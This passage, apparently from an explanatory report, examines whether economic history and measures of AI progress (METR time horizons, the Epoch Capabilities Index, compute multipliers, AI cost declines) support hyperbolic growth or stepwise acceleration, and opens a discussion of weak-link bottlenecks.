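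Cunningham and colleagues estimate how far AI is from sustaining its own acceleration. They measure its abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, and their figures imply that tripling the efficiency of algorithms raises the index by about seven points. If returns to research are 1, AI can sustain its acceleration only if those seven points triple research effort, so each point must add about 15%. Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive, after models had gained 16 points in a little over a year. That is about 9% a point, and the engineers probably overestimated the effect. By this rough calculation, AI does not yet increase research effort enough to sustain its acceleration, but Cunningham and colleagues think that each new point is adding more than earlier ones did.

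Chan and colleagues expect AI to do most AI research and development within a few years, and take seriously the possibility that it will do all of it. Most of the speedup would come from automating the last tasks. If AI instantly did work that used to take 26% of researchers' time, and they spent that time on the rest, research would go only about 35% faster. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times as fast.

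## Can the historical data tell one curve from several steps?

The idea that AI could restart the acceleration depends on growth having accelerated for most of history, and not just in a few steps. Supporters of both the single curve and the steps agree that growth rose enormously around the industrial revolution, so the farming era, from about 5000 BCE to 1700, is a better test. The growth rate should have kept rising during that era if growth was hyperbolic, and stayed about level if history moved in steps.

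In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) looked for such a rise and found very little evidence of one. Roodman and Christiano defended the single curve in the comments below Garfinkel's post. All three consider the figures poor, and they disagreed mainly about what to believe given that.

### Two histories that share four figures

Suppose historians know the size of an imaginary economy on only four dates. Their figures could fit both a hyperbola with B equal to 1 and three periods of steady growth, at 0.02% a year for 8,000 years, then 0.09% for 1,500 years, then 0.37% for 375 years.

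| Years before the singularity | Hyperbola | Three steps | Do historians have a figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 5,000 | 2 | 2.7 | no |
| 2,000 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 12.6 | no |
| 500 | 20 | 20 | yes |
| 250 | 40 | 50 | no |
| 125 | 80 | 80 | yes |

The two histories are never more than 37% apart, so an extra estimate for one of the missing dates would help only if its error were much smaller than that. Random events make the problem worse. A thousand years before its singularity, the hyperbolic economy could be lifted from 10 to 12.6 by a few good centuries.

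The two economies' forecasts differ far more than their histories. Over the 125 years after the last figure, the first economy becomes infinite and the second grows by 59%.

### Where the early figures come from

Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE come, as far as Garfinkel could tell, from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Many of the later figures are guesses too. In McEvedy and Jones's atlas, Afghanistan's population is half of Iran's in every year before 1900, and about a third of countries grow by the same percentage between the years 1 and 1000.

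McEvedy and Jones also explained that they preferred their world total for the year 1 partly because it fitted better on an exponentially rising curve. Kremer had supposed that, if they had any theory in mind, it was that population levelled off between inventions. Their remark instead suggests a bias toward exponential growth, so anyone who finds steady exponential growth in the atlas may be finding what McEvedy and Jones assumed.

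Other series don't provide much of a check. Newberry notes that Maddison drew heavily on the atlas for all his population estimates before 1500. For the year 1000, Maddison raised Mexico's population by half and doubled Peru's, but he changed only 23% of the atlas's country figures. Newberry found only two serious attempts to estimate long-run world output, De Long's and the Maddison Project's.

The economic historian Timothy Guinnane, who has criticised economists for relying on the atlas, told the Long Now Foundation that "econometric analysis of guesses is not going to lead to the truth." This is a fair warning against precise estimates of B, but even bad figures can rule out some histories if no plausible error in them would make those histories fit.

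### Was growth rising before 1700?

Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to the population figures up to 1700 and got a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1, but it is consistent with growth that slowed a little as population rose (B below zero), steady exponential growth (B equal to zero), and a hyperbola only slightly weaker than Roodman's, whose B is 0.55. When Garfinkel added later figures, the estimate of B became clearly greater than zero only once the data reached about 1750.

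When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was above zero for most of the period, but mainly because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. In Kremer's series, the population grew from 4 million to 5 million in that interval, or 0.004% a year. It then grew by 0.071% a year until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. Taken at face value, these figures show one jump in the growth rate near the start of farming, then a nearly constant rate for more than six thousand years.

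However, the appearance of level growth depends on the estimated population in the year 1. Christiano pointed out that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5, which would change the growth rates before and after that year. The table shows the value of B that a smooth curve needs to pass through the population at the start, in the year 1 and in 1600. Each row uses a different population for the year 1 and keeps the other two the same.

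| People in year 1 (millions) | Yearly growth, 5000 BCE–1 | Yearly growth, 1–1600 | B, starting in 5000 BCE | B, starting in 10,000 BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.062% | 0.098% | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 170 (Kremer's figure) | 0.071% | 0.073% | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 255 | 0.079% | 0.047% | −0.23 | 0.05 |

An error of this size is enough to change the estimate from accelerating growth to slowing growth, but too small to make the data fit a B of 1. Starting from 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, a smooth curve with a B of 1 would require a world population of only 28 million in the year 1. Chinese officials counted nearly 60 million people in China alone in the year 2. Even a B of 0.55 would require a world total of about 78 million, which leaves too few people for the Roman Empire, India and everywhere else. Roodman's model includes random shocks, so it could still be right if bad luck held growth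 back after the year 1, but the smooth curve by itself doesn't fit.

Newer data give a slightly more favourable result. Yakovenko used version 3.3 of the HYDE database (Klein Goldewijk 2024, *History Database of the Global Environment 3.3*), which replaced the 2017 version. On his fitted curve, population growth rises from 0.038% a year in 5000 BCE to 0.089% just before the break he places in 1693, while the population grows about 26-fold. This gives an average B of 0.26, which means the growth rate rose, but much less than in proportion to population.

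Yakovenko wanted to capture the main features of the record, not to test a curve against steps, and his result depends on a very different starting point. His curve has about 23 million people in 5000 BCE, more than four times as many as Kremer's series. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues merged several sources and found two long stretches of nearly exponential growth before 1700, with a halt between them. HYDE is now at version 3.5, which Klein Goldewijk (2025) describes in *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)*, but each version updates an existing reconstruction that drew heavily on the same atlas.

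These series support at most a slow rise in the rate between 5000 BCE and 1700, and a constant rate would fit them nearly as well.

### Why the whole record gives a higher B

Kremer and Roodman got larger values of B because they included the industrial era. Garfinkel shows how this can mislead with the example of a world that had no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2% a year afterwards. Its population was small when growth was zero and large when growth was 2%, so growth appears to rise with population. A regression therefore gives a B above zero, although growth was constant within each era.

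This also explains why Roodman's singularity date hardly moved when he changed the ancient figures. The fit depends mostly on recent centuries, so we can learn little from it about the distant past.

Christiano thinks Garfinkel gives the farming era too much importance. If accelerations tend to come after a certain number of doublings, a period in which the economy doubled many times contains more evidence than a longer one in which it hardly grew. Counted in doublings, the years from 10,000 BCE to 1500 are only about a third of the record. The five centuries since 1500 are another third, and growth clearly kept speeding up during them until recently.

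Garfinkel replied that a transition from farming to industry could easily take a few centuries, and that growth would speed up during it on either view. Populations also surged in those centuries after the one-off arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which let people in Europe and China farm land that had been poor for other crops. In China, this surge came with little new technology, so it is doubtful evidence for an idea feedback loop.

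### Why the pattern of errors matters

The simpler of Roodman's two criticisms of Garfinkel's method is that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is 1, when any B above zero leads to a singularity. Garfinkel accepted this and said that, with accurate data, he would count the farming era as consistent with hyperbolic growth if the estimate of B were not significantly below 0.5. His own range for B reaches about 0.5, so the farming era only just meets that standard.

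Roodman also criticizes nearly everyone who has fitted curves to long-run growth, including Hanson. They treat the distance between their curve and the data as error, but rarely specify what the errors should look like. Without that specification, any curve can be said to fit, and Roodman remarks that one could propose the Manhattan skyline as the path of world population and attribute all the differences to error.

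The usual assumption is that errors are independent, so a figure above the curve at one date doesn't make the next figure any more likely to be above it. When a curve has the wrong shape, its errors aren't independent. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 double each time. If a straight line is fitted to them by least squares, they differ from it by 2, −0.6, −2.2, −1.8 and 2.6, so they are above the line at both ends and below it in the middle.

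This could happen by chance with five numbers, but it would be very unlikely with fifty, and the pattern would then be a reason to reject the straight line even if every error were small. Roodman's own model fails this way, with output too high for the curve throughout the nineteenth century and too low since 1990. In his reply, he concedes that it may be best to see the accelerations as episodic.

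A pattern in the errors doesn't prove that there were steps, though, because real shocks can last. A country with bad institutions this century will often have them in the next, and Christiano notes that a slow doubling of output is more likely to be followed by another slow one. Roodman's equation treats shocks as independent, so the test rejects only a hyperbola with independent shocks, and one with long-lasting shocks might pass.

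That would save the curve, but if shocks can raise or lower growth for centuries, a hyperbola with shocks looks much like a series of steps. Anton Howes, a historian of invention who joined the discussion, argued that each new technology raises output only until everyone who can use it has adopted it. Growth that looks smooth is therefore the sum of many small steps, and the dispute is partly about how much a few large ones contributed.

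### The cost of extra constants

Christiano prefers the hyperbola because it is simpler. In the imaginary economy above, the stepwise history has six adjustable constants: a starting size, three growth rates and two dates. With six constants, a stepwise history can match almost any four rising numbers, so the match is no evidence for steps. With B fixed at 1, the hyperbola has only two constants, and most sets of four numbers would not fit any hyperbola of this kind.

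Probability gives a way to calculate the penalty for extra constants. Suppose that before seeing any data, you think a curve and a series of steps are equally likely, and you divide each half of the probability equally among its possible versions. The curve has one constant with ten possible values, so each version starts with a probability of 1 in 20. The steps have three constants with ten possible values each, which makes 1,000 combinations, so each version starts with a probability of 1 in 2,000. If only one version of each comes close to the data, the steps version must make the data 100 times as probable as the curve version does for the two to end up equally likely.

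A more complicated model is preferable only if it fits the data much better. Overfitting is a serious problem for Hanson's version of the steps, which has eight constants and an average error of about 2%. The ancient figures could be wrong by 50% or more, so a model that matches them to within 2% is also matching their errors.

A model is penalized less for its constants if other evidence already limits their values. Archaeologists know roughly when farming began in many places, so a model can use their dates instead of choosing from a wide range. Garfinkel argues that history supplies a good deal of evidence like this. Foragers who move camp can't accumulate much property. Farmers can, but before industry nearly all their energy came from plants, which they ate, burned or fed to animals. He thinks it would be surprising if one equation with fixed constants covered foraging, farming and industrial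 societies.

Christiano objects that Garfinkel rejects ancient population figures as guesswork while trusting a traditional sense of when the great revolutions happened, which may be guesswork too. Garfinkel also listed seven features that separate farming societies from industrial ones, including energy, education, finance and attitudes to progress. Christiano thinks that having so many differences makes sudden change less likely. If seven separate things affect growth, it should change gradually unless there is a reason for them all to change together.

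Garfinkel answers that they did change within the same few centuries, and that some probably set off others. In Allen's account of the industrial revolution, for example, trade raised wages, and high wages made machines worthwhile. Garfinkel's answer is reasonable for industry, where there are records of the changes, but it doesn't help show that growth was level beforehand. Christiano's preference for simplicity doesn't show that growth was rising. When the data are this weak, the model someone chooses depends mostly on what they already believed.

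Garfinkel also points out that the industrial revolution began in Britain, even though China had about thirty times as many people in the eighteenth century. Most economic historians doubt that China was close to an industrial revolution of its own. This counts against the idea that population alone decides where inventions happen, but it is less of a problem for the hyperbola, because Kremer's equation applies to the whole area that shares ideas, not to single countries. Christiano adds that a difference of a few centuries between two regions is well within the noise of a model that covers twelve thousand years.

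### What radiocarbon can add

Radiocarbon dates are the best hope for evidence that doesn't depend on the atlas, because they come from objects in the ground. Most of the regional series Garfinkel examined show a short, large burst of population growth, which archaeologists often attribute to intensive farming, and then a level or falling population. Averaged over the few thousand years around each burst, growth was about as fast as the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500. If these estimates are right, growth was no faster in the late farming era than in the early one.

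He took this from published graphs and didn't run his own statistical tests. He also thought there was about a one in three chance that radiocarbon data is almost useless for this question.

Christiano thinks a noisy hyperbola fits the bursts just as well. He simulated growth with continuous random shocks and found that individual runs often look like two different curves joined together. The bursts also come at different dates in different regions, and researchers may be dating the start of "intensive" farming by when population took off. Garfinkel agreed that this was possible. Bursts also aren't limited to farmers, since radiocarbon dates from Texas suggest that hunter-gatherer populations there grew in waves with long pauses between them.

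The number of dates can also be a misleading measure of population. According to Archaeology Magazine's *Analysis Suggests Farming Not Responsible for Population Boom* (2015), the dates that Zahid and colleagues used for foragers in Wyoming and Colorado came from charcoal in hearths. People who move camp leave many hearths, while a settled family may use one for years. Hearths per person could therefore fall as people take up farming, which would hide some of the growth that farming caused.

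Old remains also disappear. If 0.01% of them vanished each year, a constant population would seem to grow by 0.01% a year, because fewer remains would survive from earlier periods. That is about a quarter of the 0.041% annual growth that Zahid and colleagues measured. Archaeologists correct for such losses, but an error in the correction could easily be as large as the change in growth that would distinguish the two models.

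### Evidence that would separate the models

Growth rose around the industrial revolution, and no plausible error in the data would change that. There were roughly a billion people in 1800. If population had always grown by 1% a year, as it has on average since, a single person would have become a billion in about 2,100 years, so growth before 1800 must have been far slower. The data are too uncertain to establish that growth was proportional to population throughout the farming era. They are consistent with both a weak hyperbola and a few steps, and Karnofsky's description of the record in Cold Takes, as a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, seems about right.

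Better estimates of world totals could help distinguish one curve from several steps. In the imaginary economy, the two histories differ by 26% to 37% on the dates between the known figures, so the estimates would need to be accurate to within perhaps 10%. Estimates of the population in 3000 BCE are unlikely to be that accurate.

Regional evidence is more promising. Researchers could date the arrival of farming from crop remains, without looking at population, and then check whether growth rose at that date and stayed higher. Finding this in many regions would be strong evidence for a step. If growth instead kept rising within the farming era as populations grew and exchanged more ideas, that would support the hyperbola. China's long population registers would be especially useful, though Garfinkel recalls that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by as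 much as 15%.

Each side would also have to commit to a complete model. One fair test would be to fit both models to the data up to a given century, use each to assign probabilities to growth in the next, and repeat this for later centuries. Extra constants that only match past accidents would then make the forecasts worse. Roodman's version of the hyperbola could already be tested this way, because it specifies how the shocks work.

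There is not yet an equally complete model of growth in steps. Roodman knows of no simple set of equations in which the present state of an economy produces occasional revolutions. Taken literally, Hanson's sum of exponentials implies that industry already existed two million years ago but was too small to notice. Garfinkel mentions models with a more believable mechanism, in which industry overtakes farming once technology is good enough. Someone would still have to add random shocks to such a model and fit it to the same data.

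## Do direct measures of technology grow faster than exponentially?

Population and output measure technology only indirectly, and the ancient estimates of both are poor. Direct measures, such as the cost of a battery or the number of calculations a computer does in a second, are far more accurate, but they cover only the past century or so. They show that progress in information technology has sped up, but not whether it followed a hyperbola or sped up in a few steps. For the newest measures, which track AI, whether growth accelerates can also depend on the units.

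### Costs that fall at a steady rate

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) studied 53 technologies. Costs tended to fall exponentially, as in Moore's law, but at a different rate for each technology. When a cost falls at a constant rate, the amount a dollar buys grows at a constant rate, so B is zero.

In Farmer and Lafond's model, a technology's cost falls by the same percentage each year, plus or minus a random shock. The shocks add up, so forecasts are less accurate further into the future. Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from past dates using only earlier data. The errors roughly followed the distribution that the model predicts. If the annual percentage decline had generally been increasing, the forecasts would have repeatedly been too high. The shocks could still hide a mild acceleration.

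Time may not be the real cause of the decline. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

cost = a·Q^(−w)

Here Q is everything produced so far, and a and w are constants. If Q grows at a steady rate, cost falls at w times that rate, so Wright's law and Moore's law give the same curve. Scientific American credits this point to the political scientist Devendra Sahal and reports that production grows exponentially for a wide range of products. The two laws are therefore hard to tell apart. In the forecasting tests of *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, and when the cost forecast from one was too high, the forecast from the other usually was too. Kremer had similar difficulty separating the effect of population from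 that of the calendar year.

### Six series from information technology

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, used longer series and got a different result. They studied six measures: how much data fits into a given volume, how fast a cable carries data, how many calculations a machine does per second, and the cost of each. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century. Earlier researchers had taken all six to be exponential.

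The main curve that Nagy and colleagues fitted is the growth equation g = s·y^B in another notation. B was statistically significantly above zero in all six series, but the singularity dates were too uncertain to be useful.

They also addressed the problem Roodman raised about errors. Their model allows a series that is above the curve one year to stay above it for a while, so a run of such years doesn't count as many separate pieces of evidence. They then compared four kinds of curve, using a score that penalises extra constants.

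| Curve | Growth rate | Constants | Result for the six series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | constant | 4 | rejected in all six |
| Two exponentials joined together | changes once | 6 | better than the hyperbola in five |
| Double exponential | itself grows exponentially | 5 | worse than the hyperbola in four |
| Hyperbola | rises as a power of size | 5 | singularity at an uncertain date |

Apart from the plain exponential, the curves scored too closely to rank clearly. The fitted curves are nearly identical over the years with data but diverge widely afterwards. Nagy and colleagues expect the two-piece exponential to forecast badly, because a trend that has changed once may change again. The economist William Nordhaus had treated such a change as real and found a major break in the trend of computing speed around the Second World War. So even with good data, a test that firmly rejects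 steady exponential growth can't distinguish hyperbolic growth from a one-time change in the growth rate.

### How S-curves join up

The two studies are compatible because Farmer and Lafond follow single technologies, while each series in the 2011 study follows a task across several technologies, such as data storage on punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks and optical disks.

A single technology usually follows an S-curve. It improves slowly while engineers learn how to make it work, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. If each technology improves tenfold before it stalls, and a successor takes over every 20 years, performance rises by about 12% a year on average. On a logarithmic chart of two centuries, this looks like a straight line with small ripples, although no single technology grew exponentially for long.

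If the first successor takes over after 20 years and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, the intervals are 20 years, 15 years, about 11 years and so on. They add up to 80 years, so the chain approximates a hyperbola with a singularity 80 years after the start. If the intervals lengthen instead, growth slows. The shape of the whole curve therefore depends on when successors arrive and how much better they are, and a slowdown in one technology is weak evidence about that shape. Extending the curve assumes that another successor exists.

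The 2011 study's method smooths the transitions between technologies. It keeps only figures that set a new record, so a technology enters the series when it beats its predecessor, and the slow early part of its S-curve is left out. Each series also contains only a few changes of technology. That may be why a smooth curve and a single break fit about equally well.

### Kurzweil and the spacing of milestones

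According to *Watching the Law of Accelerating Returns* (2007), the inventor Ray Kurzweil observed that Moore's law continued an improvement that had begun with electromechanical, relay and vacuum tube computers, and that the rate of improvement had been increasing. He then extended this observation to technology as a whole and called it the "law of accelerating returns".

Accounts of the law differ on what kind of growth it predicts. *Watching the Law of Accelerating Returns* describes exponential growth, while Nagy and colleagues cite Kurzweil for the double exponential in their table. Neither kind of growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Nagy and colleagues note that some equations in Kurzweil's 2005 book can produce a finite-time singularity, but that he rejected them in favour of the double exponential. The "singularity" he forecasts is a tipping point in human history rather than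 a date at which his curve becomes infinite.

The evidence from computing is good, but it doesn't extend to all technology. The technologies Farmer and Lafond studied improve at many different rates, and there is no obvious way to average progress in batteries with progress in vaccines. Kurzweil tried to get around this by using lists of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer. He plotted the time between each milestone and the next against how long ago it happened. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line.

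Bellina and colleagues fitted two such lists, which run from the origin of the Milky Way to modern times. They measured the rate of change as 1 divided by the gap between successive milestones. For the first list they got

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the year. The second list gave a singularity in 2027. A thousand years before the singularity, the first formula gives a gap of about 490 years, and a hundred years before it a gap of 49.

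People chose the events, and their choices can make change appear to accelerate. Suppose something equally important happened every year, and a historian listed one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps would be 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so change would appear to speed up tenfold each time. The list would fit a hyperbola with a singularity at about the date of writing, even though nothing had accelerated.

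The fitted formula matches this habit closely. It implies nearly five milestones in each tenfold span of time before the singularity, whether the span runs from 1,000 to 100 years or from ten billion to one billion. An author who gave each span about the same space would write such a list. The chart adds to the effect because the gap after an event can't be longer than the time since it happened, so no point can lie above the diagonal, whatever the events are.

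The biologist PZ Myers argued that recent events look more important on Kurzweil's chart because we know them better. Kurzweil had combined fifteen lists to avoid relying on one person's judgement, but that doesn't remove a bias that all the lists share. Theodore Modis, a physicist whose own list was one of the fifteen, objected to Kurzweil's forecast. He argued that the milestones could be the first half of an S-curve, with change peaking around the present and slowing afterwards.

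Change surely did accelerate between the first cells and the first cities, but we can't tell from the lists of milestones by how much. Biased selection alone would produce a singularity date close to the present. Bellina and colleagues add that researchers have wrongly treated the milestone and population hyperbolas as the same process. Total population follows a hyperbola, whereas for milestones the yearly rate does, and the total number of milestones rises much more slowly.

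### The cost of AI and the length of its tasks

The data series for AI are short and change quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Roodman, who modelled world output, now writes for Epoch AI. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

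The cost of a given score falls 13-fold a year on average, or about 47% a quarter (Roodman 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). That is 18 times as fast as the cost of lithium batteries fell, and 54 times as fast as the cost of electricity fell in the century to 1973. If these multiples compare continuous rates, battery costs fell by about 13% a year and electricity costs by about 5%.

A fast decline isn't necessarily accelerating, though people often use "exponential" to mean "fast". MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* quotes a popular book, *The Second Machine Age*, as saying that batteries don't improve exponentially, since they are chemical devices and not digital ones. But a steady 13% annual fall in their cost is also exponential. In AI, coarser evidence suggests that prices have fallen at the 13-fold rate since late 2021, so the decline has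 been very fast without clearly speeding up. For any given score, the decline slows from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. AI companies also sell at a loss, which would exaggerate the rate of decline if the subsidy were growing, but not if it were constant.

The length of task that AI can complete does seem to have accelerated. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and has each model try the same tasks several times. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate to find the model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is a measure of difficulty based on how long people take, and the model itself usually works much faster.

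In March 2025, METR first estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The post *METR Time Horizons* describes growth of about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, which means the doubling time fell from about 230 days to 110.

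If the horizon followed a hyperbola, its doubling time would fall linearly. Greenblatt's two yearly figures are too few to test this, because any two points lie on a line, and a single change from one steady growth rate to a faster one would fit them as well as a hyperbola does. The doubling time fell by 50 days in the year between them, and if it kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero in about 2028.

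METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fits much better than a hyperbola or a straight line. That comparison uses models released up to March 2025, so it leaves out most of the faster period. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tried steady, accelerating and levelling-off curves for the underlying ability, and found that the data couldn't show which was right. The evidence for or against a hyperbola is therefore weak.

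More recent models haven't helped much, because the test can't measure their horizons precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Its predecessor, released ten weeks earlier, had a horizon of about five hours, so the improvement was anywhere from almost nothing to 13-fold. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Small choices of method also change the estimates more near the top of the range. When METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models changed less.

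The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans, and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time. The doubling time would be affected if the error grew with task length, for example because METR had hired more capable people to time the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check for this.

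In November 2026, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

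Work inside companies also looks different from the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, whereas a constant gap would only delay the trend.

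### When the scale decides the shape

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, shows less dramatic growth for the same models. Epoch AI estimated its growth at about 14 points a year since September 2024. The Epoch Brief of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best and ahead of the trend. GPT-5, which OpenAI released fifteen months earlier, scores 150, so the recent pace is closer to 19 points a year.

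On a graph, the index rises in nearly straight lines, while time horizons curve upwards. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that both show the same trend on different vertical scales. Each time the horizon grows by a given factor, the index rises by roughly the same amount.

To say whether a quantity grows exponentially, we first have to know that we are measuring it in the right units. Some changes of scale preserve the type of growth. If we measure y² instead of y, every growth rate doubles, but an exponential stays an exponential, and a hyperbola keeps its singularity date, though B halves. Taking logarithms changes the type of growth, because it turns an exponential into a straight line. Exponentiating turns a straight line into an exponential, and an exponential into a curve that grows faster than exponentially.

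Percentage growth is meaningful for population, since twice as many people is a definite amount, but not for Epoch's index, which has no natural zero. The scale is also arbitrary, and the first version gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 instead of 150. Even the spacing between scores depends on Epoch's assumption that a model's chance of success rises along a particular S-shaped curve as its ability increases relative to a test's difficulty. A different curve would space the models differently.

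The horizon is measured in real units, hours, but ability may not be proportional to it. Lewis points out that the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis also finds that a model's horizon doubles with about every extra 6% of METR's tasks it solves, so steady gains in the share of tasks solved appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

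A tenfold increase in time horizon isn't equally hard for AI at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed through the easy range by early 2025, which could explain part of the speedup around 2024, but not why horizons kept growing quickly after they left it.

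The clearest case comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests models' research skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding program always runs the experiments. A model that matches the score of the best human expert on a problem with half as much computing has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

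The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models had been doubling every 14 months, but since December 2025 it has doubled about every three months. When Jaffe and Sherburn measured the same models by their final scores, performance doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration.

Both results can be right because progress on a hard problem slows over time. Suppose an expert scores 50 after 5 hours of computing, 60 after 10, 65 after 20 and 67.5 after 40. A model that scores 60 in 5 hours has a multiplier of 2, because the expert needs 10 hours to reach that score. At 65 the multiplier is 4, and at 67.5 it is 8, so the last doubling required only 2.5 more points. Steady gains in score would therefore make the multiplier accelerate. If the expert's score approaches 70 but never reaches it, a model that scored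 above 70 would have an infinite multiplier.

A similar infinity can arise when ability is measured by task length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds little support for a singularity in METR's own measure, and proposes comparing models' reliability with people's at each task length. On that scale, a model at least as reliable as people at every length has an infinite horizon, even though its ability is finite. A singularity in such a measure means that AI has overtaken people, but doesn't show how fast AI improves afterwards.

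Lewis concludes that no scale measures AI ability in general. That seems right, but some scales measure things that matter in themselves. A company deciding what to automate cares about dollars per task. The compute multiplier is more relevant than the final score to whether AI speeds up AI research, because it measures how much more a fixed amount of computing can accomplish. The multiplier accelerated, though the evidence covers only eight problems over less than a year.

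### Faster progress from faster investment

Even a real acceleration doesn't show that progress is causing faster progress. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage, say 20%, each time total production to date doubles. If that total doubles every six years, costs fall by 20% every six years. If more investment then makes it double every two years, costs fall by 20% every two years. This threefold speedup comes from the added investment rather than from earlier improvements in the technology, and the trend will slow again when production growth slows.

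Something like this may have happened with time horizons. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded. Suppose a company starts by using 1% of its computing for this method and increases that amount tenfold each year, while its total computing triples. The method would take up all of the company's computing in less than four years, and after that it could grow only as fast as the total.

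Separating the two causes requires data on companies' inputs as well as their outputs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to do this from inside one company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's AI has improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI's own help with research, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy draws the same distinction, since its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" excludes acceleration due to computing or other inputs, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

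METR's estimate is the best direct evidence on the cause, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A doubling of pace within about a year could also be a one-time jump. To support hyperbolic growth, the pace would have to keep rising as the models improve, including in years when spending on computing grows no faster than before.

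## Would bottlenecks or physical limits prevent an explosion?

Better technology doesn't always lead to much more output. An ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) takes this comparison from Jones and notes that the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year throughout. Jones's explanation is that people still do the tasks that computers can't, and those tasks limit total output. If so, AI could improve enormously without causing explosive growth. Other critics expect governments to restrict AI, customers to prefer human services, or energy and land to run short.

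### Weak links

Most products require many tasks, and a surplus of one rarely makes up for a shortage of another. Economists call such tasks weak links. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily tasks can replace one another. If the price of one task falls by 1% relative to another, buyers use σ% more of it relative to the other. For an economy with many equally important tasks, the standard formula is

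output = (average of x^a)^(1/a), where a = 1 − 1/σ

Here x is the amount of each task that people or machines do. When σ is below 1, a is negative, and even an unlimited amount of some tasks gives only limited output. Hanson combined his growth modes with the same kind of CES formula, but with a positive a.

Suppose there are ten tasks, people do one unit of each, and σ is 0.5. Then a is −1, and output is 1 divided by the average of 1/x, so it starts at 1. If AI raises nine of the tasks to a thousand units each, output rises only to 9.9. Raising them to a million units each brings output to just under 10, the limit while the tenth task stays at one unit. But if AI raises all ten tasks to a thousand units, output is 1,000.

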